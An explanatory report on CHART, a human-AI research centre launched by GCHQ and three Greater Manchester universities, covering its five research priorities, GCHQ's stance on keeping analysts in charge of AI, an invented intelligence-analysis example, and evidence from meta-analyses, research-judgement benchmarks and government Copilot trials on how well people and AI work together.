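# CHART, the Human-AI Research Centre of GCHQ and Greater Manchester's Universities

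## What is CHART, and who is taking part?

The Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART) is a British research centre set up to study how people and artificial intelligence can work together in government and national security. GCHQ, the UK's intelligence, security and cyber agency, and three universities in Greater Manchester announced it on 23 November 2026. Almost everything publicly known about the centre comes from one press release, the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*. The university presents the research as a contribution to the future of work in general as well as to national security.

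Arizona State University has a separate centre also called CHART, the *Center for Human, Artificial Intelligence, and Robot Teaming*. It too works on national security, drawing on computer science, robotics, law, art and social science.

### GCHQ and its analysts

GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) is one of the UK's three main intelligence agencies. MI5 deals with threats inside the country, MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, and GCHQ specialises in communications and data, work that goes back to the government codebreakers of 1919. In a 2026 job advert, *NCSC AI Security Architect*, GCHQ describes its task as identifying, analysing and disrupting threats, including terrorism, cyber-attacks and espionage. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's lead authority on cyber security, is part of GCHQ. The agency therefore has reason to care about AI both because its own staff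 may use it and because it advises others on how to use technology safely.

Intelligence analysts turn collected information into judgements for decision-makers such as ministers and military commanders. According to Civil Service Careers' *Working in Intelligence Analysis*, more than 2,000 analysts work in UK government departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers). Analysts often have to draw conclusions from incomplete information, and are expected to point out the gaps and convey how uncertain they are. A reader may act differently on "the group probably has the material" than on "the group has the material".

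GCHQ's recruitment advert, *Intelligence Data Analyst*, describes staff using purpose-built technology to gather information from different sources, including a high volume of data from internet-connected devices. New analysts train full-time for nine months and must work entirely from the office. The agency credits its analysts with helping to prevent several terrorist attacks in a single year and with halting a major cyber-attack from North Korea. GCHQ chose these examples to attract applicants, but they give an idea of how much can depend on an analyst's judgement.

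### Language models and agents

A large language model, one of the two kinds of AI system that matter most here, answers questions and carries out instructions in ordinary language. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. It builds each reply fragment by fragment. It can summarise a long report or translate a message in seconds, but it can also produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so the wording gives readers few clues about which are which.

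An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. Most current agents are built around a language model. A person gives the agent a goal, and the model picks an action, such as running a search or opening a file. Ordinary software performs that action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit.

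The difference matters for anyone who has to check the work. An analyst who asks a language model to summarise a single report can compare the summary with the original. If she instead asks an agent to search six databases and draft an assessment, the draft rests on dozens of choices about what to look for and what to leave out, and she may have seen none of them. The analyst and the agent form a human-AI team, the usual term for one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task.

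### The partners

The three universities are the University of Manchester, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Salford. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, joins them as a national research partner. There may be other national partners, since Telecompaper's *GCHQ, Greater Manchester universities launch human-AI research centre*, a trade-press notice of the launch, mentions "national research partners such as the Alan Turing Institute" but names no others.

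GCHQ had a partnership with these universities before CHART. In December 2021 it formed a "Security and Trust Partnership" with them and a fourth university in the North West, Lancaster, as described in the University of Salford's *Salford announced as University Partner in GCHQ initiative* (2021). The University of Manchester called the arrangement a pilot. Lancaster is not part of CHART.

The centre will combine technology research with social and behavioural science, the study of how people think, decide and behave in groups. This is probably its most distinctive feature on paper. Computer scientists can measure how often a model gets an answer right, while psychologists can study whether a tired analyst notices the wrong answers. Whether she feels able to overrule the system in front of her manager also depends on her organisation. The University of Manchester filed the launch under its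 Faculty of Humanities, which fits this emphasis.

The centre's behavioural side also has a precedent, as GCHQ was already bringing social scientists into its research at Manchester two years before it announced CHART. In September 2024 the University of Manchester advertised a fellowship in cross-cultural social psychology, hosted jointly with GCHQ's Classified Research Programme and provisionally running from January 2025 to April 2026. The advert, *Research Associate* (2024), asked for a project designed in consultation with GCHQ staff.

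CHART's partners also plan to work with industry on tools for both civilian and security use. To take a hypothetical example, software that shows which passages of a long file support each line of a summary could help an intelligence analyst as well as a solicitor or a hospital manager. Civilian use might also help the research, since people outside the agencies could try such a tool on material that is not secret and find its faults.

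### The five research priorities

The partners have named five priorities: trust, understandable AI, shared understanding, human control and accountability, and the workforce. These came from consultation within the national security community, meaning the UK intelligence agencies and the government bodies that work with them. The guide to the community by CfNS (2025), the government's College for National Security, has entries for GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, but also for the Treasury, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. The priorities are best read as what practitioners want to know, and academics starting from gaps in the published research might have chosen different ones.

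The work on trust concerns when a person should rely on an AI system. An analyst who accepts every machine translation will pass on its mistakes, while one who retranslates every line gains nothing from the machine. Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A common failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Good calibration, a close match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, can help. If a system gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence in each, about eighty should be correct.

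Understandable AI is about whether people can follow how a system reached its output. Researchers distinguish explainability, which is how well a system's output can be accounted for in terms its user understands, from interpretability, which is how far people can work out what happens inside the model. A language model can give a readable reason for its conclusion without anyone knowing whether that reason played any part in the computation. This makes things difficult for analysts, who have to justify their judgements to the people acting on them and cannot rely on the system's apparent confidence to do so.

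The priority on shared understanding concerns how people and AI systems can reach the same understanding of a task, including the person's goal. Human colleagues do much of this without noticing. If an analyst says "find out what you can about this company", a colleague who attended the morning meeting knows that she means its owners, and that last month's report already covered the directors. An AI system has only the instruction and whatever background someone has supplied. A language model that guesses wrong wastes one reply, but an agent may spend an hour on the wrong task and return something that looks complete.

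Human control and accountability covers which decisions should stay with people, and who answers for a decision that a person and a machine made together. Human oversight is the general term for arrangements that let a person check, correct or stop an AI system. Having a person in the process does not guarantee much control by itself. For example, an official who must approve 500 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day is responsible for all of them on paper, but he has less than a minute for each and so controls very little. Research on this priority would have to examine people's time, information and authority as well as who is formally responsible.

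The final topic, the workforce, concerns how AI will affect the jobs, skills and training of the people who work with it. One worry is deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they leave the work to a machine. If an AI system takes over the first reading of incoming reports, junior analysts may lose the routine work that taught them to spot odd details. Some years later, the agency could have few people able to catch the system's errors. Trust would then be a problem again, and a worse one, because a person who no longer reads the raw material has little basis for doubting a summary of it.

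### What the partners have not announced

At the launch, the partners named the centre's subject and members but said little about how it will run. They announced no budget, director, staff numbers, duration or publication policy. As of 5 December 2026, CHART was less than two weeks old and had no known research, so the partners may still provide some of these details.

CHART's size is hard to judge mainly because there is no public figure for its funding. GCHQ's involvement does not by itself explain this omission, because the government gave an initial funding figure of £8.22 million when it launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners included GCHQ and the Alan Turing Institute, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. Without a comparable figure for CHART, an outsider cannot tell whether it is a large new programme or a modest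 amount of money spread over existing staff.

A job advert from the summer before the launch is the best available clue to how the centre might work. On 5 August 2026 the University of Manchester's *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming* (2026) invited applications for up to three fellowships on how people and AI "can and should work together". The same three universities host the posts jointly, with support from the UK Government, initially until March 2028. The advert mentions neither CHART nor GCHQ, so any link is an inference, but it seems likely given the same universities, the matching subject and the national security setting.

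Applicants for the fellowships need a relevant PhD, completed or submitted, and expertise in behavioural science, AI, machine learning or some combination of these. They propose their own project, which successful applicants must then revise in consultation with government colleagues to fit government priorities and the demands of national security work. The University of Manchester describes those demands as a balance between large possible gains in efficiency and a strong regulatory regime. Each fellow will have one or more mentors in both the university and government, and must be eligible and willing to apply for national security clearance.

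The advert says fellows will be expected to try to publish in academic journals, subject to approval from the government sponsor, and that some of their work may be classified and go only to the UK Government and its partner organisations. If CHART adopts the same rules, outsiders will see only part of what it finds, and the sponsor will help decide which part.

The fellowships are a poor guide to CHART's size, because they may be only a small part of it or a separate scheme with the same hosts. Three salaries at the top of the advertised range would total about £138,000 a year before pensions and overheads, a small sum compared with the Laboratory for AI Security Research's opening grant.

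## Why does GCHQ want this research, and why in Manchester?

Since at least 2021, GCHQ has said publicly that AI should help its analysts reach judgements, not reach them on the analysts' behalf. This leaves open how analysts can work well with a machine that does part of their job. The question has become more pressing as GCHQ has moved from describing what AI might do to describing what AI already does in its operations.

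### The 2020 report

GCHQ commissioned the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank in London, to study the use of AI in national security. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) draws mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people from the national security community, so readers cannot trace many of its findings to a source. The researchers also removed or reworded some material after consulting their project partners, though they say this did not influence their conclusions.

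They identified three broad uses for AI. The most immediate was office work, such as managing data, handling job applications and checking that staff follow the rules on searching databases. In cyber security, software could learn what normal activity on a network looks like and react to anything unusual faster than a person could. In intelligence analysis, AI could transcribe and translate intercepted speech, pick out items worth reading from very large collections, and look for patterns in individuals' behaviour.

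They concluded that none of these uses could replace human judgement. They were most sceptical about software that predicts what a particular person will do. Terrorist attacks are rare, so a statistical model has few past cases to learn from, and the attackers have differed so much in background and motive that no consistent profile exists. A model may also give no weight to a detail that matters a great deal in one case because that detail made no difference in earlier ones.

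The rarity of attackers adds to the difficulty. Suppose a programme screens a million people, ten of whom are planning an attack. If it flags nine of the ten and only 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a thousand of its warnings would be right, and someone would still have to work out which ones were.

Babuta and colleagues instead recommended "augmented intelligence", in which software gathers information from several sources and flags the important items, and a person decides what they mean. They warned that an analyst might come to defer to the software, so that the machine in effect made the decision even though a person signed it off. They wanted designers to show margins of error in a form that people without technical training could use, and analysts to treat the output as one source to weigh against others.

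### How GCHQ took up the argument

GCHQ adopted most of this the following year in its own paper on the ethics of AI, *Pioneering a New National Security*. Northumbria University's *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'* dates the paper to 25 February 2021 and records that GCHQ drew on the 2020 research. GCHQ expected AI to collect information and highlight what mattered, and its analysts to review the results. It wrote that the software was "not yet sophisticated enough" to make independent decisions based on what it found about individuals.

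GCHQ made an exception for cyber defence, because an attack can spread through a network in seconds and few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a person to approve its response. So even in 2021 the agency promised that a person would approve every action only where AI drew conclusions about people, and accepted that some defensive systems would have to act alone.

Four of CHART's five priorities appear in this paper in some form. GCHQ worried about systems that nobody can understand, and about who can account for decisions based on them. It said it would test each system's reliability and maintain a plan for its whole life, because a program that recognised malicious software well a few years ago may do badly on today's. It also promised AI training for staff at every level, including senior leaders.

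Nothing in the paper closely matches the priority on shared understanding, probably because of what AI could do at the time. GCHQ described AI as good at narrow, well-defined problems and poor at broad or ambiguous ones. A program that sorts images into two groups has far fewer chances to misunderstand what its user wants than an agent given a loosely worded request.

Other parts of the two documents are also out of date. In 2020 Babuta and colleagues gave as an example of rapid progress GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. They also reported a widespread belief that AI with the range of a human mind was many decades away. Few people at the leading AI companies would say that now. The case for human judgement would be much weaker today if it depended only on what the software could not do.

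But the case also rests on responsibility. A minister who orders action against someone needs a person who can explain the evidence and answer for it if it proves wrong, even when the model is more accurate. Greater accuracy may make checking the model's output harder, since an analyst who rarely finds errors has less reason to keep looking. In December 2026, one of Britain's intelligence chiefs was still urging developers to keep people involved in all key decisions, according to SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026).

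### What GCHQ says it does now

The clearest recent statement came from GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, in the agency's first annual lecture at Bletchley Park, its wartime home. She gave the lecture on 27 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*. She said GCHQ was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations". Frontier AI refers to the most capable models of the day. The full text, in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), lists three uses: improving algorithms, translating foreign languages, and finding rare items in large amounts of data.

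Two of these, translation and search, were among the possibilities in the 2020 report. Keast-Butler confirmed in the lecture that GCHQ now uses frontier models for both, but she did not say how much, which models it uses, what their error rates are, or how often a person checks the results. She said the agency was doing this "responsibly and ethically", which an outsider cannot test from the lecture alone.

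She also announced that GCHQ had developed a blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability, which would build AI agents into defences that work at machine speed. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's headline, *GCHQ unveils AI cyber security system as UK enters moment of consequence*, goes a little further than the speech, since a blueprint is only a plan. The plan would still apply the exception from 2021 on a national scale. If agents act in seconds, people will have to exercise most of their control beforehand, by deciding what the agents may do, and afterwards, by reviewing what they did.

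Keast-Butler argued for moving quickly because the UK and its allies have a narrowing window in which to stay ahead in technology and data, and because China has become a technology superpower. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since issued stronger warnings. *Cyber chief*, an NCSC news item from November 2026, warned that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, an NCSC blog post from December, discussed how frontier models change the risks for all organisations.

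These warnings give GCHQ a reason to adopt AI quickly. Quick adoption makes research on human-AI teams more useful, because an agency with less time to learn from its own mistakes benefits more from knowing in advance which ones its staff are likely to make.

GCHQ acknowledged in 2021 that most investment in AI in the UK came from the private sector and that it had much to learn from outside the agency. In the lecture, Keast-Butler spoke of new partnerships with frontier AI laboratories and of advanced research and development in Manchester. She did not name the laboratories or describe the Manchester work, so it is unclear whether she was referring to CHART, which launched six months later.

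The laboratories know their own models best, but they have less opportunity, and perhaps less reason, to study GCHQ analysts at work. University psychologists and social scientists could do that research. A joint centre could also help with recruitment, because it gives GCHQ access to specialists who might never apply for a job there. GCHQ's 2026 job advert *NCSC Cyber Physical AI Researcher* offers £45,841 a year for an on-site post, far below what a leading AI company can pay.

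In October 2026, a month before the CHART announcement, the NCSC also added an AI chapter to its research problem book, a collection of problems it wants researchers to help with. The chapter's introduction discusses how frontier AI affects cyber attackers and defenders, whereas CHART covers the people who use AI and the organisations they work in. The two will overlap wherever a person has to supervise an AI system that defends a network.

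### One analyst's task, step by step

The following example shows where the five priorities would cause trouble in practice. GCHQ's workflows are secret, so the task and all the numbers are invented. The opening steps loosely follow David Anderson's 2016 review of bulk interception (the collection of communications in large quantities), as summarised by Babuta and colleagues. In that account, GCHQ chooses which communications links to collect from, filters out the traffic least likely to be useful, and searches the rest. Analysts then decide which results to read.

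Suppose a minister wants to know whether a foreign trading company is sending machine parts to a country under sanctions. An analyst passes the question to an AI agent, which has to turn it into a set of searches. To do this well, the agent needs to share the analyst's understanding of the question. She knows that the minister cares about missile parts and that the company often trades through a subsidiary with another name. If the agent has neither fact, it may miss the subsidiary and retrieve messages about harmless exports of farm machinery. It may also retrieve the private messages of employees who have nothing to do with the matter, and GCHQ's analysts must be able to justify each search of bulk data as necessary and proportionate.

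The searches return 200,000 messages, of which 40 are relevant to the question. An AI filter passes 400 messages to the analyst, including 36 of the relevant ones. She can judge the filter only by these 400, and it looks impressive to her because nearly one in ten is useful and she has been spared months of reading. The other four relevant messages are among the 199,600 that the filter discarded, and the company may cancel the order in one of them.

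Her trust in the filter should depend on how much it misses, which is difficult to check. If she read 500 of the discarded messages at random, she would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the four. She would learn more by planting messages she knows are relevant and counting how many get through, though the result would apply only to messages like the ones she planted.

Next, a language model translates the 36 messages, some of which are in Chinese. Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, so a short message may not make clear whether the company has sent the parts or is about to. An English translation usually has to specify one or the other. The model writes "we shipped the parts", and she cannot tell from this sentence that another reading was possible. If the model gets the meaning of two messages wrong, 34 of the original 40 have now reached her intact. She cannot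 have a linguist check every translation, so she needs to know which ones are doubtful. This is a problem for both the work on trust and the work on understandable AI.

The system then drafts an assessment that the company has probably delivered the parts, citing six messages. Four of them repeat a claim that one salesman made to his colleagues, so the six are weaker evidence than six independent messages would be. To notice this, the analyst must be able to trace the draft back to the messages and see how each one supports the conclusion. A fluent paragraph of reasons would not be enough, because the model could write one equally well for a conclusion that rested on the salesman alone.

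Finally, she reports to the minister, who may impose sanctions on the company or ask an ally to stop a ship. Human control and accountability become practical matters here, because the report goes out on her authority but software chose the messages, translated them and wrote the first draft. If her manager gives her ten minutes to approve it, she has time to correct the wording but hardly any to reconsider the judgement. Her organisation has to decide how much of the earlier work she must repeat before it can fairly hold her responsible.

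The workforce priority affects every step. An analyst who has only read the drafts may miss a salesman's boast that a predecessor who spent years reading raw messages might have recognised.

### Why Manchester

GCHQ's presence in Manchester, the universities' existing work and regional research policy are all plausible reasons for putting CHART in the city. The headline and summary of the University of Manchester's announcement do not give a reason.

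GCHQ already had a base in Manchester. Its 2021 paper listed a new team in the city centre as one of its three main locations, alongside its headquarters in Cheltenham and its offices in central London. It had also set up an Innovation Co-operation Lab in the city, where government and private companies could learn from each other, and was working with local start-ups. By 2026 Keast-Butler was describing Manchester as one of the hubs where British and American codebreakers work side by side, so GCHQ uses the city for operations as well as for meeting companies and academics.

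Being close by matters more for this subject than for many others, because researchers studying how analysts use AI need to talk to analysts and, ideally, watch them work. For classified material, that means going to a secure building, whereas a mathematician can often work on an abstract version of a secret problem from anywhere. The University of Manchester's 2026 advert for fellowships in human-AI teaming, which may or may not be part of CHART, is consistent with this. Fellows will be based at one of the partner universities but must be in Manchester several days a week, and are expected to live in the North West or be willing to move there.

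The universities had relevant experience. The University of Manchester set up a research cluster on AI trust and security shortly after the NCSC and a public research funder recognised the university as an academic centre of excellence in cyber security research. The university said the humanities had much to contribute to this field, an emphasis that CHART shares. N8 Research's *The North West Partnership for Security and Trust* describes GCHQ's wider partnership with universities in the region, which covers research, skills, innovation and public engagement, and also aims to benefit national prosperity. Students who meet GCHQ through such work may later apply to join it, without having to move to Cheltenham or London.

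Government policy also favoured a location in the north. The UK has long concentrated public research spending in London, Oxford, Cambridge and the surrounding regions. In its Levelling Up white paper of February 2022, the government set a target of raising public investment in research and development outside the Greater South East by at least 40 per cent by 2030. It also put £100 million into "innovation accelerators" in Greater Manchester, the West Midlands and the Glasgow City Region. The government elected in 2024 continued to fund regional innovation. In 2025 it announced a Local Innovation Partnerships Fund of up to £500 million, with Greater Manchester among the areas to benefit.

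The partners have not announced a budget, so it is unclear whether any of this money will reach CHART. Regional policy alone is a weak explanation for choosing Manchester, since it would have suited a centre in Leeds or Birmingham equally well. GCHQ's site in the city and its existing ties with the universities explain the choice better, though the wish to move public work out of the South East may have helped bring the agency to Manchester.

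## Do people who work with AI do better than people or AI alone?

On average, people perform better with AI than without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the human-AI team did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working separately.

Suppose an analyst judges 70 of 100 cases correctly alone and 80 with advice from an AI system. Researchers call this improvement over the unaided person human augmentation. They use the term human-AI synergy only when a team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the AI alone would have judged 85 cases correctly, the analyst and the AI have achieved augmentation but not synergy.

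Augmentation seems the natural measure for an agency that has ruled out leaving the work to a machine, as GCHQ did in 2021 for conclusions about individuals. Synergy still matters, because comparing the team with the AI alone shows how many extra errors come from keeping a person in charge. Five extra errors in a hundred may be worth accepting to have someone who can explain the judgement and answer for it, but an agency can't know the number unless it also tests the AI alone.

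### Experiments with older and newer AI

Experiments measure performance in different ways, such as accuracy, speed or marks for quality. To compare results, researchers convert each one into an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means the average person in the better group beats about 69 per cent of the other group.

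Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems made predictions or sorted things into categories rather than writing text. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of 0.23.

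The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. Teams beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where it was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which the task changed but the interface and the AI's accuracy, 73 per cent, stayed the same. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone, barely better than guessing, and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its advice.

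A rough calculation shows how that can happen. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, the two would disagree about 48 reviews in every hundred, and the AI would be right about 33 of those. A combined accuracy of 69 per cent would then mean that people chose the right answer in only about 29 of the 48. They caught some of the AI's mistakes, but they also sometimes overruled it when it was right. The researchers suggest that people who are worse at a task overall are also worse at telling when the AI is wrong.

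The kind of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image. The gain is uncertain, because only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks and the margin of error includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is more certain.

In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Someone writing a report can instead supply the argument and leave the routine passages to the AI. The imaginary analyst investigating a trading company had both kinds of work, because they had to write a draft and judge whether the company had delivered the parts.

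Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams beat unaided people by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two partners working alone by 0.35.

The margins of error overlap, and the studies covered different people and tasks, so the difference between the two shortfalls doesn't show that teams are getting worse. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the newer shortfall shrank to 0.20 but did not disappear, even though the newer systems can do far more.

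The 2026 figures warrant some caution. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so many participants probably used models well behind today's. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, in which case 0.53 is somewhat too high.

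The shortfall of 0.35 is based on only 54 of more than 450 experiments. The others did not test the AI by itself, so they cannot show whether the person improved on the AI's performance or made it worse. Results also varied so much between experiments that GCHQ could not use either average to predict how well, say, a linguist would do with a translation model.

The pattern suggests that if AI improves and overtakes people at more tasks, its advice should help them more, but they should find it harder to improve on what the AI would have done alone. This may not hold if people and AI do different parts of a task. In the 2026 analysis, teams that split the work did better on both augmentation and synergy, though the researchers who chose to split it may also have picked tasks that were suited to being split.

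### Is the person still the stronger partner?

Two 2026 studies of research judgement give opposite answers, largely because judgements could be checked against results in only one of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose the next experiment and draw conclusions from it. It set eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one specialist chip. Everyone described their experiments to the same AI coding agent, which wrote and ran the code, so programming skill mattered little.

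Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at leading AI companies, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it typically matched that attempt's score with less than half the computing time. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

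This is a recent change. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, scored 0.03 on the same scale. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, however quickly a model reached it, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

The experts were still better at some things. The strongest of them first measured how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model solutions the researchers examined contained a wholly new idea, but neither did any of the experts' solutions.

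The models also benefited from getting a clear score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, both became roughly half as efficient. Claude Opus 5.0 went from slightly ahead of the experts to well behind them. That comparison is unfair to the model because the experts always had a score, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

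*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) looked at judgement where no such score exists. It compared models' choices between pairs of proposals for AI safety research with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50. The estimate for other researchers was 77 per cent. Each model's score had a margin of error of about ten points, so most models were hard to distinguish from guessing.

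To produce the human answers, researchers first scored the proposals separately. They agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, so even specialists found this difficult. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A reader of *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

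A test like this cannot show that a model has better judgement than researchers, because the model loses marks wherever it disagrees with their preferences. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limit, because it compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what researchers chose to publish in 2026. The agents, which worked from papers published up to 2025, fell well short, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach.

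Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided part of this problem by trying to run every experiment that the models proposed, including those they ranked last. Six models proposed 415 small experiments, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choices beat a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they beat the first experiment each model proposed.

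None of these studies tested people and AI working together. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. But the studies do indicate that AI may already be ahead of people where feedback is quick and reliable. In those conditions, people working with AI have tended to do worse than the AI alone.

Intelligence analysts often don't get that feedback. An analyst who reports that a company has probably shipped missile parts may wait years to learn whether she was right, or never find out. That makes her work more like judging research proposals than improving a score. Her agency also has difficulty telling whether she or the model is the better judge, which it would need to know to decide how much weight to give each.

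### Government trials of AI assistants

Most of the British evidence from outside the laboratory comes from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In the largest trial, 20,000 officials in twelve government organisations had access to it from October to December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without it.

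The 26-minute figure came from a survey that 7,115 users answered. Each picked a range for the time saved per day, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and the Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints. Users had to imagine how long their work would have taken without Copilot, which is difficult even for someone with no opinion about the tool. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody measured what the officials produced in the time they reported saving.

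The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial but measured time savings more strictly. For its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 users spent one week keeping a diary of each task they used Copilot for, recording how long it took and how long they guessed it would have taken without Copilot. The department then counted time as lost if users had spent it on output they did not use, or on tasks they took on only because they had Copilot.

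This adjustment cut the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours per task to half an hour, and on editing from 1.7 hours to 0.4. The saving on presentations disappeared, while drafting held up best, at 1.3 hours. The adjustment is arguably too severe, since a task that someone attempts only because a tool makes it easy may still be worth doing. But it showed that an assistant can create work as well as save it, which the larger survey had missed.

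The department also watched a few people at work, some with Copilot and some without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used it. The table gives the average times in minutes and seconds, and accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
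| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only eleven people took part, so a single skilled or careless person could account for any of these differences. The slides are still a useful warning about relying on reported time savings. Users in the cross-government survey reported saving 19 minutes on presentations. The officials the department observed also finished their slides faster with Copilot, but they made far more mistakes, which a survey about time would have missed.

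The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved with Copilot had made anyone more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either. However, productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so the result does not show that Copilot had no effect. Some users said they had put the time into more strategic work, while others had used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

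A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence. After adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The figure is still based on self-reports, and staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, so users may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not capture.

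Users of AI coding assistants in a separate trial reported a larger saving of 56 minutes per working day, according to the government technology blog's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025). The trial's report warned that optimism might have led people to overestimate the saving, as Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* noted.

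Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI would avoid the bias that arises when enthusiasts volunteer to use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has designed a pilot that does this, using tasks that simulate common work activities and need no specialist knowledge.

The three Copilot trials also date from late 2024 and early 2025. Current models would probably make better slides and spreadsheets, so the detailed results are a poor guide to what AI can do for an office today. But asking people how much time they saved is a weak measure whichever model they use, and it would be just as weak in a trial of GCHQ's tools.

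Some of the complaints apply directly to intelligence work. Policy staff told the Government Digital Service that Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources that contained several opposing opinions. Participants who tried agents on a folder of files found that the agents had trouble identifying which documents an answer came from. Analysts have to weigh conflicting sources and show where each claim came from, so they could end up spending the time saved on a first draft checking it.

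### When more activity does not mean more output

Programmers leave a detailed record of their work, so researchers can measure how AI affects their output without asking them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The developers doubled their number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

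The researchers found little sign that developers gamed the public target, for example by splitting one change into two. The changes did not get smaller, and each developer's output began to rise only when they started using AI, doubling after about nine months. Developers also worked about one more day a month, and a larger share of their activity took place outside normal hours, so some of the increase came from extra work. The researchers acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplished.

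Demirer, Musolff and Yang came closer to measuring that by tracking work through to finished software. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also found a sharp rise in activity, counting 16.46 million public code changes credited to an AI tool in September 2026, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier. It cautioned that such counts do not establish how much more usable software exists.

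Much of the gap probably comes from the steps that AI has not sped up. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours: four to write the code and six to agree what the feature should do, review it and test it. If AI halves the writing time, the feature takes eight hours, and the team can finish 25 per cent more features in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, each feature would still take six hours, and output could rise by only two-thirds.

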